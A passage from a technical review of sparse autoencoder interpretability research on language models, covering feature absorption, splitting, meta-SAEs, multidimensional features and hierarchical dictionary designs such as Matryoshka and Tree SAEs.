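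No SAE matched the probes' overall accuracy. When few latents were active per token, the first-letter latents tended to be right when they fired but missed many words. With more latents active, they missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones. This comparison alone doesn't establish absorption, because the probes had the advantage of being trained on the correct answers.

The experiment on "short" is more convincing. The "starts with S" latent did not fire on this word, but a latent for variants of "short" did. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). This is about a fifth of the "starts with S" latent's similarity, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero had by far the largest effect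 on the model's preference for the correct letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. So the model was using the part of the "short" latent that encodes the first letter.

To measure how common this is, they counted words that the probe classified correctly but that none of the main latents for the letter fired on. They called a case absorption only if one other latent had a much larger effect than the rest and pointed slightly in the probe's direction. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and more often in those with more latents or fewer active at a time. They also found it in SAEs for two other small language models, including TopK SAEs like the one Gao and colleagues trained. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases where the main latent fires weakly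 or several latents together take its place.

Ordinary splitting also occurred in the same experiments. For example, one SAE had separate latents for lowercase and uppercase L. A classifier using both latents was much better at recognising words that start with L than a classifier using only one. Both latents are easy to find and label, so this split does little harm.

We don't know how far the first-letter results carry over to features such as deception. The synthetic experiments suggest that absorption is milder when the general feature is sometimes missing. That may happen in the many real categories that have borderline members, whereas "short" always starts with S. But nobody has a complete list of deceptive sentences to check a "deception" latent against, so its exceptions could go undetected. For safety work, missing one could matter more than the effort of writing a thousand extra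 labels.

### Whether dictionaries find basic units

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise more coarsely. If this were right, splitting would eventually stop, and a finished list of labels would be possible in principle. But the objective gives no reason to expect this, because the infinitely wide dictionary that Gao and colleagues described would also score well on it, and that dictionary only lists the network's states.

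Leask and colleagues tested the idea with trained dictionaries. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further. Their main experiments used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents.

The test for completeness adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the added latent supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so latents are divided into these two groups by their cosine similarity to the closest latent in the smaller SAE, with a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2. The merged "corgi" latent, which has a similarity of 0.707 with "dog", would fall just above the threshold and be classed as information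 the smaller SAE already had.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10 percent. A larger dictionary therefore adds new features as well as dividing old ones, and someone who always uses a small dictionary to save work will miss some of them.

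Enlarging the dictionary has diminishing returns, though. Doubling it from 768 to 1,536 latents lowered the reconstruction error by 18 percent, while doubling it from 49,152 to 98,304 lowered the error by only 6 percent and added 49,152 latents to label. L0 stayed close to 43 in all the larger SAEs, so the extra latents did not make individual tokens noticeably simpler to read.

Some latents in the larger SAEs closely resembled several latents in a smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". Bricken and colleagues had also noticed that latents both split and merged as dictionary size increased, so the relations between sizes did not form a simple tree. To find out whether these latents could be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a *meta-SAE*, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE takes each latent's direction as input and learns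 to reconstruct it from a few directions of its own.

The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, and an average of four were active for each of the 49,152 latents in the original dictionary. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with E. A latent for rugby had parts for sport, Ireland and words starting with R. Many parts also resembled latents in ordinary SAEs of similar size. Replacing the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from such an SAE made its reconstructions only slightly worse.

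These results are good evidence that many latents have meaningful parts, but the parts don't account for the whole latent. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, so the test didn't require the model to distinguish Einstein from another German physicist. The parts may not be basic units either. Training favors sparsity in the meta-SAE too, so its latents could also be merged from simpler parts.

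Dictionaries of the same size agree fairly well. In the GPT-2 experiments, 94 percent of latents had a match above the 0.7 threshold in another SAE of the same size. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two networks with different random starting weights. The median correlation between the activations of each latent and its closest match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This makes it unlikely that the latents are accidents of a single training run, but it doesn't show that they are basic units, because the same penalty would favor the same merged latents every time.

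Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size for the task. They used the single best latent to classify text in eight datasets, and dictionary size affected accuracy differently in each. They also removed up to 50 latents related to one concept and measured how selectively this affected a classifier for that concept. The effect tended to become less selective or weaker as the dictionaries grew, though not steadily. Splitting could explain this, since removing 50 latents would not eliminate a concept spread across hundreds.

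### Features with several dimensions

The dog example gives every breed a direction at right angles to the others. Real networks may fit such categories into much less space. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, base a nested dictionary on an earlier finding by Park and colleagues about language models. In that account, the vector for "corgi" is the sum of a vector for "dog" and another that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The vectors that distinguish breeds form the corners of a solid shape in a space of few dimensions. The sum supports the addition in the example, but the small shared space means the breeds might be better described as one feature with several dimensions than as a list of separate features.

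Engels and colleagues found a cluster of SAE latents in GPT-2 whose reconstructions of weekday names form a circle. A position on a circle takes two coordinates to describe, while a latent has only a direction and a single strength. Anthropic's researchers later acknowledged in a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread that this work had exposed some unclear writing in their descriptions of features as directions.

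Seven latents would be enough for seven weekdays. A continuous quantity, such as the time of year, is harder. Suppose that a network represents it by a vector of length one that can point anywhere on a circle. Four latents, pointing both ways along two axes, can reconstruct every vector perfectly with at most two active. If only one latent may be active, a dictionary has to cover the circle with many similar directions and use the nearest:

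| Latents spaced evenly around the circle | Average share of the vector's squared length lost |
|---|---|
| 8 | 5.0% |
| 16 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.3% |

Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, but the error never reaches zero. The sum of activations also favors having more latents, averaging about 1.27 for the four latents and close to 1 for the 32. A larger dictionary can therefore keep producing narrower latents, perhaps for early March and then for the first days of March, although the network represents only one thing, the time of year as an angle. A reader would learn more from that description than from any number of labels for the narrower latents.

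Bricken and colleagues suggested in 2023 that curved features like this one might explain why their latents kept splitting. They also recognised that this affects their conjecture about true features, because if some features are continuous shapes, there may be no correct number of latents to find. It is still unclear how much of the splitting in large language models has this cause, since merged features could equally well produce a cluster of similar latents.

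### Elephants and their attributes

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that the features a model uses in its computation need not form a dictionary for its activations. Its example is a hypothetical language model with a thousand features for animals, such as "elephant" and "parrot", each with its own direction. These directions all lie in a fifty-dimensional space that is also spanned by the directions of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness, so the vector for an elephant is exactly the sum of the vectors for its attributes.

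A later layer that uses the animal's identity projects this vector onto the "elephant" direction, and one that uses its size projects it onto the "size" direction. Both readings are correct, and they don't have to add up to the original vector, whereas the active features in a dictionary do. If "elephant" and all its attributes are active at their correct strengths, the decoder adds the elephant once as an animal and again as a sum of attributes, and the result is twice as long as it should be.

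A sparsity penalty pushes attributes out of the dictionary. Suppose the fifty attribute directions are orthogonal and each contributes equally to an elephant vector of length one. Describing the elephant by its attributes gives an L0 of 50 and a sum of activations of about 7.1. With a single "elephant" latent, both are 1. The dictionary would contain a thousand animals and no latent for size, even if the network uses size all the time.

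One reply is that an ordinary dictionary can hold directions for both animals and attributes. If each animal also had its own direction, separate from its attributes, a small, furry, pink elephant would be the sum of "elephant", "small", "furry" and "pink", and a small, furry, pink rabbit would share the last three latents. That is a good sparse description, but it changes the example, in which the animal vectors contain only the attributes.

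Another version of the reply keeps the example but uses attributes only for departures from the typical animal. An ordinary rabbit activates "rabbit", and an unusually small one activates "rabbit" and "small". This gives short descriptions and accurate reconstructions. But the "small" latent doesn't activate on ordinary rabbits, even though the network represents them as small. The latent means "small for its kind", and labeling it "small" is the same mistake as labeling the latent that excludes corgis "dog".

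Bushnaq's network is hypothetical, so it shows only that a dictionary could fail in this way. Whether the animals or the attributes are the better units depends on what the later layers do. If those layers use only size, furriness and the other attributes, the attributes are better, because fifty numbers describe everything that the thousand animal latents do. But if the network stores how long elephants live, and none of the attributes encodes lifespan, some later layer has to recognise the elephant as a whole, and a reader needs a name for it.

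### Artefacts or finer descriptions

The word "the" is a common example in the dispute about narrow latents. One of the larger dictionaries trained by Bricken and colleagues has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to this word in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. The network might represent "the" and the subject of the text separately, in which case the sparsity penalty has merged them into one latent for each context. Or the network might represent "the" in physics as a single feature.

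*Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* takes the view that narrow latents can be combinations of broader features. If "the", "mathematical prose" and "topology" are separate features, a small dictionary would first combine the pair that occurs together most often, giving a latent for "the" in mathematics. A larger dictionary would also have room for the rarer combination with topology. Broad latents would then seem to split into narrower ones even though the network contains no features that specific. This explanation fits the observed pattern well, but so does the idea that the network already contains the narrow features and larger dictionaries gradually uncover them.

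Bricken and colleagues expected the second explanation to be at least partly true. A network that represents "the" and physics separately has to predict the next word by adding two sets of scores, one for words that follow "the" and one for words common in physics. Representing the combination as a unit allows sharper predictions. Separate latents are easier to justify for the word "die", which is an article in German and a verb or noun in English, because the words that follow it differ so much between the two languages.

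They also found that narrower latents raise the scores of more specific words. A latent for "the" in mathematics raises the scores of words like "denominator" and "theorem", and a narrower one for "the" in machine learning raises those of "dataset" and "classifier". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their network has only one block, so a latent's direct effect on the output scores is essentially linear. If the narrow latent were just the sum of "the" and "machine learning", its effect would be the sum of their effects, which would still raise the score of "dataset". The narrow latent would support the second view only if it had an effect that this sum doesn't predict.

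Another possibility is that the narrow latents mostly reflect patterns in the text. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries in each of the network's weight matrices and trained a dictionary on the shuffled network. It contained many latents for single words. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. Some of the structure in the original dictionary must therefore come from what the network learned. But the experiment can't rule out merging, because a trained network could have separate, meaningful features that the penalty combines.

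*Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* proposes penalising similarity between decoder directions, which would discourage clusters such as separate latents for "the" in a hundred contexts. If the narrow latents were artefacts, the dictionary should reconstruct activations almost as well without them and might recover rare features it had missed. One reader tried this with 8,192 latents on a one-layer model, and the reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828, while L0 rose from about 17 to 18. The loss is small, but it comes from a single quick run, and the reader did not report what the new latents meant. Another reply to the essay argues that too much splitting is still better than too little, since researchers can trace a computation through features that a dictionary has cut into smaller pieces. This is probably true for one prompt, where few of the pieces are active, but a general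 account of the network requires someone to put the pieces back together.

Even a successful test of this kind would only describe the activations. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods which decompose activations in isolation are likely to find features that explain the activations' statistics, which may differ from the features the network computes with. The same objection applies to meta-SAEs. An "Einstein" direction might divide neatly into "scientist" and "Germany" even if no later layer uses those parts separately. In the comments on the Apollo post, one of its writers grants that the argument is not decisive, but maintains that finding parts in the activations doesn't show that the model uses them.

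Testing how later layers respond to these directions would give more decisive evidence. An experimenter could add the direction for "the", the direction for physics, and then both to the same activation, and compare the effects on what the network computes next. If the effect of adding both is close to the sum of the separate effects, the two broad latents describe the computation and the narrow latent for "the" in physics is unnecessary. If some neurons respond only to the combination, the narrow latent describes something the network computes. The test would work less well for corgis, because adding "corgi" without "dog" puts the network in a state it never reaches on real text. It would also have to be repeated for many latents, since "die" in German could be a real unit even if "the" in physics is an artefact. Decomposing the weights offers a separate check. If the number of latents keeps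 growing with dictionary size while the number of weight components levels off, the extra latents probably don't correspond to extra mechanisms in the network.

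## Dictionaries that arrange features in a hierarchy

When a dictionary merges "dog" into its latents for breeds, readers lose one general label and have to learn many specific ones. Several research groups have changed how they train SAEs to keep general latents alongside specific ones. If this works, a reader could learn a few thousand general labels and look up the specific ones only when needed.

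Researchers use "hierarchy" to mean three things, which could reduce different parts of the work of interpreting a dictionary. The first is a division into broad and narrow categories, such as "dog" and "corgi", which leaves fewer labels to read if the broad ones are enough for the reader's purpose. The second is a rule that a latent may fire only when its parent fires. A reader who sees that "dog" is inactive on a token can then ignore every breed there, though the total number of labels stays the same. The third is a set of groups that researchers make from the latents of a finished dictionary. Grouping doesn't change the latents or their activations, so it saves work only if one label can replace the labels of a whole group.

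A dictionary's categories can form a hierarchy even if a broad latent doesn't fire whenever a narrower one does. For example, after absorption, the "dog" latent is still broader than the "corgi" latent, but the two never fire together.

### Nested prefixes

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and train the first few to reconstruct the input without help from the rest. They choose several prefix sizes, from a small part of the dictionary up to the whole, and add up the errors:

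$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of prefix sizes, and the last term helps revive latents that have stopped firing. An ordinary SAE is the special case where the only size in the list is that of the full dictionary.

The corgi example shows why this works against absorption. Suppose the shorter prefix contains only the "dog" latent and the longer one contains both latents. The activation vector for a corgi is $d + c$. If the "dog" latent fires on every dog, the shorter prefix reconstructs $d$ and misses only $c$, so its squared error is 1. If the "dog" latent is silent on corgis, the shorter prefix misses all of $d + c$, and its squared error is 2.

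| "Dog" latent | Squared error on a corgi, first latent only | Squared error, both latents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on every dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Silent on corgis | 2 | 0 | 2 |

An ordinary SAE is trained only on the error with both latents, which is zero with or without absorption, so the sparsity penalty favors absorption. With nested prefixes, absorption adds 1 to the error on every corgi. If an L1 penalty applies once to the whole dictionary, absorption lowers the penalty by only 0.59 times the sparsity constant, so it would reduce the total loss only if that constant exceeded 1.7.

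This protection depends on "dog" being in an earlier group than "corgi". If both are in the same group, every prefix contains both or neither, and the loss treats them as an ordinary SAE's loss would. In the main dictionary that Bussmann and colleagues trained, the last group holds 34,816 of the 65,536 latents. Training puts the latents that reduce the error most in the early groups. This favors common features, so a rare general feature may end up in the same group as its special cases.

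The general latent may not match the general feature exactly either. If one dog in ten is a corgi, the "dog" direction that minimizes total error, ignoring sparsity, is tilted about 3 degrees from $d$ towards $c$. The tilt makes the full reconstruction of other dogs slightly worse, but it helps the short prefix reconstruct corgis.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic features arranged in a tree. The general latents kept firing when their special cases were present, but those of an ordinary SAE did not. They then looked at a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents, one latent responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". Its counterpart in a dictionary of 1,000 latents no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and its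 latent for female names still fired on both.

Their largest experiment used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with five prefixes ranging from 2,048 to 65,536 latents. They compared the Matryoshka SAEs with six other SAE designs of the same size. The closest comparison is BatchTopK, which, like the Matryoshka SAEs, keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

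| Average of 40 latents active per token | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

The large improvement in absorption came with a small loss of two percentage points of variance explained. With more latents active, the reconstructions preserved Gemma's next-token predictions about as well as those of the other designs. Automated labels were about as accurate as for BatchTopK, but training took around 50 percent longer. Most scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while those of other designs often got worse.

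These results are good evidence that training can greatly reduce absorption. They are weaker evidence about rare features, since almost every word has a first letter and the latents for letters should easily get early places. Results were also less favorable on a model that plays chess, where researchers know many of the features a dictionary should contain, such as which piece stands on a square. Matryoshka SAEs recovered these features about as well as other designs when few latents were active, and somewhat less well when more than 150 were. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that counts this high are unrepresentative, because the chess model's activations have only 512 dimensions. That could explain the decline, but not why Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage at lower counts.

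Adding more levels didn't help much. A version with ten prefixes had slightly less absorption than one with five, but its reconstructions preserved the network's predictions much less well, and its latents were harder to label. A version with three prefixes preserved the predictions better but had more absorption.

### A small dictionary inside each latent

A Matryoshka SAE is still a flat list in which any latent can fire with any other. The design of Muchane and colleagues builds the hierarchy into the network. It has an ordinary TopK dictionary at the top, and each top-level latent has a small dictionary of its own, which runs only when that latent is active. The reconstruction is

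$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \Big( z_j d_j + \Pi_j^{up}\, \text{SAE}_j\big(\Pi_j^{down} x\big) \Big)$$

where $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the activation and direction of top-level latent $j$. The matrix $\Pi_j^{down}$ maps the input into a space of four or eight dimensions. There, the small dictionary picks the best match among 16 or 64 sub-latents, and $\Pi_j^{up}$ maps the result back. On a corgi, the "dog" latent would add $d$ and its sub-latent for corgis would add $c$. This copies the geometry that Park and colleagues found in language models.

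In this design, "corgi" can't stop "dog" from firing, because "corgi" would then stop firing too. But "dog" can still fire very weakly on corgis while the sub-latent supplies nearly all of $d + c$, and the full reconstruction is just as good. Muchane and colleagues discourage this by adding the error of the top level alone to the loss, multiplied by 0.1. In the corgi example, the weak firing of "dog" then raises the loss by about 0.1, compared with 1 for the Matryoshka SAE. This weaker penalty may matter in practice. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) tested this design and found that parents and children reliably fired together but that their activation strengths were poorly correlated, which it calls "soft absorption".

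Muchane and colleagues trained their hierarchical SAEs on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected as the model processed Wikipedia articles in many languages, and compared them with ordinary TopK SAEs. With 64 sub-latents per parent, the hierarchical SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE that needed four times as much computation. The small dictionaries add little computation because only those of active parents run. The hierarchical SAEs also had less absorption on first letters, and their absorption rose more slowly as the dictionary grew.

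The comparison of reconstructions gives the hierarchy an advantage, because with 32 top-level latents active, up to 32 sub-latents can be active too. A reader may therefore have to read 64 labels on a token instead of 32. An SAE with about 16,000 parents and 16 sub-latents for each also has more than 270,000 labels in total. These are easier to search because a sub-latent can fire only when its parent does, so only 512 sub-latents are possible on any one token.

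Muchane and colleagues also checked whether the hierarchy reduces duplicate latents for different languages. They translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight most active latents on the last token. English and French versions shared an average of 3.8 of the eight in the hierarchical SAE and 3.1 in the ordinary one. The other language pairs showed similar gains. These gains are modest, and on average more than half of the eight latents still differed between English and French in the hierarchical SAE.

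The learned hierarchies are often readable. A latent for marriage has sub-latents for divorce and engagement, and one for the Bay Area has a sub-latent for Stanford. But a parent's label sometimes names only a broader topic. Divorce isn't a kind of marriage, so a reader can't assume that what is true of the parent also holds for the child. Muchane and colleagues still found some latents hard to interpret, and reconstruction remained far from perfect. *Digging Deeper* (2026) uses a similar design in which each parent can have several active sub-latents, which would allow more detail but require more labels per token.

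### Subtracting one latent at a time

An ordinary encoder computes all the latents' activations from the same input. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace this with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing that picks latents one after another. It starts with the input as the remainder, $r = x$, and repeats

$$j = \arg\max_i \; d_i \cdot r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - (d_j \cdot r)\, d_j$$

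Each step finds the latent whose direction best matches the remainder and subtracts that latent's contribution. The new remainder is at right angles to the direction just used, so later latents describe what earlier ones missed. Suppose a corgi's vector is $2d + c$, where the "dog" part is twice as strong as the "corgi" part. The algorithm picks "dog" with an activation of 2, then "corgi" with an activation of 1, which leaves no remainder.

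This works only if training has produced those two latents. A merged latent that points along $2d + c$ would match the vector better, with a dot product of 2.24, and would be picked first. Subtracting it would leave nothing for "dog" to explain. Subtraction therefore favors separate general and specific features only when the dictionary can't store the combination.

Costa and colleagues tested the method on 20 synthetic features, 11 of them general and nine specific. When the specific features were independent or moderately correlated, their SAE recovered both levels. Ordinary ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. A Matryoshka SAE avoided it in some runs, but in those runs its latents for related specific features pointed partly away from each other, unlike the true features. This result is less favorable to Matryoshka training than the synthetic test by Bussmann and colleagues, possibly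 because Costa and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps instead of 40,000.

In four image models, matching pursuit also gave better reconstructions than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. After training, researchers can increase the number of active latents until the error is small enough, whereas a TopK SAE can get worse when that number changes. But each additional latent requires another comparison with the dictionary, so matching pursuit is slower than encoding in a single pass.

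The evidence from language models is less encouraging. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs trained on GPT-2 small. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction, but it showed much more absorption and splitting than an ordinary TopK SAE, and its latents were harder to label. Merging of the kind seen in the "corgi" latent could explain this, but Cao and colleagues did not test that. Costa and colleagues built their method to find out what dictionaries miss when features have a certain hierarchical structure. They don't present it as a better SAE for general use, and they warn that it may suit other structures badly.

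### Learning which latents belong together

Muchane and colleagues give every parent the same number of children, chosen in advance. In a Tree SAE, latents can move to new parents during training, so a common or complicated feature can have more children than a simple one.

Cao and colleagues divide the latents into two or four levels and give each latent below the top at most one parent. If latent $i$ has parent $p$, its activation becomes

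$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if } f_p^*(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The loss adds up the errors of the reconstructions from the top level, the top two levels and so on, as in a Matryoshka SAE. A child whose parent rarely fires has little chance to learn. Every few thousand steps, the training procedure therefore reassigns any child that has been inactive for more than 10 million tokens to a parent with a large total error per child. Halfway through training, it detaches any children that are still inactive from their parents, so part of the dictionary may end up flat.

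The main experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents and between 32 and 80 active per token. Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and were about as easy to label. They reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. Cao and colleagues also report more permanently inactive latents than in other designs, which they attribute to the rigid rule about parents. Training took less than three hours on one A100 GPU. Because GPT-2 small is old and small, these results are little evidence of how much compute the method would need, or how well it would work, on a current frontier model.

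Cao and colleagues also analyse more generally how to recognise a parent. Earlier work mostly required the parent to be active whenever the child is, but they show that this condition accepts many false pairs. One latent responded to times, such as weekdays and "morning", but also fired weakly on some political words, so it seemed to be the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat". Another had no recognisable meaning but fired on a fifth of all tokens, so it seemed to be the parent of many unrelated latents.

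They add a condition on directions. They train a linear probe to recognise the tokens on which the child fires, then measure the cosine similarity of the probe's direction with the parent and with the child, and take the smaller value. If the probe for corgis points along $d + c$, the latents for $d$ and $c$ each have a similarity of 0.71 with it, which is a high score. The political latent scored low with its supposed parent. The condition isn't enough on its own, because an absorbed "dog" latent and a merged "corgi" latent also score 0.71, although they never fire together.

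Tree SAEs contained many more pairs that met both conditions than the other designs did. This result calls for some caution because Cao and colleagues devised the score and designed the training to raise it. Some pairs in their trees still failed the test, so a reader would have to check the links as well as the labels.

Many features don't fit a tree in any case. A "blue square" latent belongs equally under "blue" and "square", and the "Einstein" latent from the meta-SAE experiments had half a dozen parts. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes another recent design, by Luo and colleagues, that learns features and their links together, but it too produces trees. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, allow a latent to have no parent, one or several. They score a whole set of parents by how well their combined output matches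 the child's:

$$S(c, P) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_c d_c - \sum_{p \in P} z_p d_p \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_c d_c \rVert_2^2}$$

The averages cover inputs on which the child $c$ is active. If "blue square" is exactly the sum of two orthogonal features of equal strength, then "blue" alone scores 0.5 and the two together score 1. The method also requires that adding the child to its parents improves the reconstruction. Adding this "blue square" would not, so the method would reject the link as redundant. If the network represents something extra about blue squares, the method could keep the child.

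Shen and colleagues use the resulting graph to repair absorption. They split a child latent's direction into components along its parents' directions and a remainder, then transfer those components to the parents' activations. For example, a merged "corgi" latent with an activation of √2 would become "dog" at 1 and the breed's own direction at 1, with the same reconstruction. But their method accepts a parent only if it is active on a large enough share of the inputs that activate the child. As defined, it would therefore miss a "dog" latent that absorption had completely stopped from activating on corgis, which is the case that most needs repair.

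They recovered every parent in a synthetic example, and their graphs scored better than trees on activations from real language models. Allowing several parents probably makes the graph more accurate, but it loses some of the simplicity that made trees attractive. A reader who follows "blue square" upwards finds two general labels and has to know how they combine.

### Grouping latents after training

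Researchers can also look for a hierarchy in existing dictionaries, without training a new one. Bussmann and colleagues did this with ordinary SAEs of increasing size. They compared the activations of each latent in a small dictionary with those of latents in a larger one, on the tokens where the larger dictionary's latent was active. They scaled the similarity by the ratio of the two latents' maximum activations and drew a link if the result exceeded 0.6. Repeating this with still larger dictionaries produced several levels. Some latents had more than one parent, so the researchers kept only the best match to display the result as a tree. They don't regard these trees as complete pictures of the model.

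Similarity of direction is an alternative to similarity of activity, but the two can disagree entirely, as the corgi example shows:

| Dictionary | Share of corgis on which "dog" fires | Cosine similarity of the two directions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents, $d$ and $c$ | 100% | 0 |
| Absorbed, $d$ and $(d+c)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0% | 0.71 |

Comparing the activity of two latents reveals a hierarchical relation between them only when they are separate, whereas comparing their directions reveals it only when one has absorbed the other. A large dictionary probably contains both cases, so a researcher who relies on one measure will miss many of these relations.

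*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* found a similar pattern in practice. Graphs built from an ordinary TopK SAE covered about a third of its latents. The categories were sensible, and latents under the same parent were similar, but children rarely fired with their parents. Across several designs, graphs built after training covered at most about half the latents, and only one, from a variant of the Matryoshka SAE, had more than two levels. A reader would therefore still have to read about half or more of the labels individually, and a shallow tree has few intermediate levels at which to stop.

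In an early example of grouping by direction, Gao and colleagues found that about a quarter of their latents lay mostly in a subspace with a quarter of the dimensions, and the rest lay mostly in the remaining dimensions. Latents in the smaller group each responded to fewer than 100 different vocabulary tokens, while some in the larger group responded to as many as 1,000. The two groups reflect real structure in the dictionary, but they are too coarse to replace millions of individual labels.

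### Stopping at the upper levels

How useful a hierarchy is in practice depends on how much a reader can learn without reading its lowest level. Bussmann and colleagues give figures for a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents, and Cao and colleagues chose similar proportions for their sparsest four-level Tree SAE. The figures for Muchane and colleagues' design can be calculated from its settings.

| Dictionary | Labels at the top level | Labels in all | Active at the top level, per token | Active in all, per token |
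|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | 2,304 | 36,864 | 22 | 32 |
| Tree SAE | 1,536 | 24,576 | 21 | 32 |
| SAE with 16 sub-latents per parent | about 16,000 | over 270,000 | 32 | up to 64 |

In the first two, about 6 percent of the labels cover roughly two thirds of the latents active on an average token. A reader who learned only those labels would recognise most of a page of results. On a single token, though, the hierarchy spares the reader only ten or eleven labels. It therefore matters much more to someone who wants a general account of a network than to someone studying one prompt.

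A reader who recognises most of the active latents can't necessarily predict what the network will do. Bussmann and colleagues compared each prefix of this Matryoshka SAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE of the same size and similar sparsity. The ordinary SAEs explained more of the variance and preserved next-token predictions better, and their advantage was greater for the shorter prefixes. So someone willing to read only 2,304 labels would get a more faithful account from an ordinary dictionary of that size. The advantage of the Matryoshka SAE is that the same general labels remain valid when the reader adds more specific ones.

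The design with sub-latents is even less suited to stopping early, because its training gives the top level's own error a weight of only 0.1. In the corgi example, the "dog" latent alone leaves half the squared length of the vector unexplained. How much this matters depends on the behaviour being explained. Whether a verb should be singular or plural doesn't depend on the breed, but the network may need the breed to predict the next word after "the Queen's favourite dog, a". In one of the SAEs trained by Muchane and colleagues, a parent latent for ratings has a sub-latent for ratings agencies such as Nielsen. A reader would learn from the parent's label that a passage concerns ratings, but not that the network is about to name an agency.

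Bussmann, Muchane, Cao and their colleagues did not ask people or language models to predict a network's behaviour from the upper-level labels alone. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. A judge could choose the network's most likely next word from several options, first seeing only the general labels active on a token and then seeing the specific labels too. If the specific labels barely improved accuracy for some kinds of text, readers could safely skip them for those texts. The reconstruction results so far suggest that readers usually need the specific labels.

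A hierarchy could also reduce the number of interactions to explain. In the earlier example with ten breeds, restoring a general "dog" latent would cut the connections to later latents from fifty to five if the later latents don't depend on the breed. If they do, the reader has to explain the five general connections and up to fifty specific ones. These dictionaries describe activations at a single layer and contain no connections to later layers, so they can't show which case is more common.

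### Categories in the data or parts of the computation

Any text that mentions dogs and corgis contains nested categories, so a dictionary trained to find a hierarchy might find one even if the network never uses "dog" as a separate quantity. This is a version of Apollo Research's objection to decomposing activations in isolation, and it is more serious when the training objective rewards hierarchies.

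The researchers' main reply is that language models represent concepts in a hierarchy. Muchane and colleagues based their design on the geometry that Park and colleagues had found, and Costa and colleagues argue that methods should start from observed properties of a network's representations. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) supports this reply with evidence from four language models and five subject areas. Linear maps could recover relations between parent and child concepts from the activations, in subspaces of roughly 150 to 250 dimensions. Moving activations along the directions found this way changed the next-token predictions, so these directions affect later layers. But these results don't show that the particular parents in a learned dictionary are the ones the network uses.

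Bussmann and colleagues found that their reconstructions capture less variance than those of BatchTopK SAEs but, with enough active latents, preserve the next-token predictions about equally well. They think this may mean that their latents better capture what the network represents. That is plausible, but the missing variance might instead be irrelevant to the next token, in which case the result would not be evidence for or against the hierarchy.

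They also found that removing the latents for one concept had a more selective effect on classifiers trained to recognise various concepts. In another test, removing latents for gender did more to correct a classifier that had learned to confuse gender with profession. Both tests show that the dictionary separates the concepts better. But the researchers trained the classifiers, so the results don't show what the network's own later layers use.

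*HiPACE* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the parent latent has a special role. In SAEs for Pythia-160M, parent and child directions had comparable causal effects. The paper concludes that the effect belongs to the subspace shared by a whole family of concepts rather than to a single parent direction. It might then be better to interpret "dog" and its breeds as one unit with several dimensions than as a parent with a list of children.

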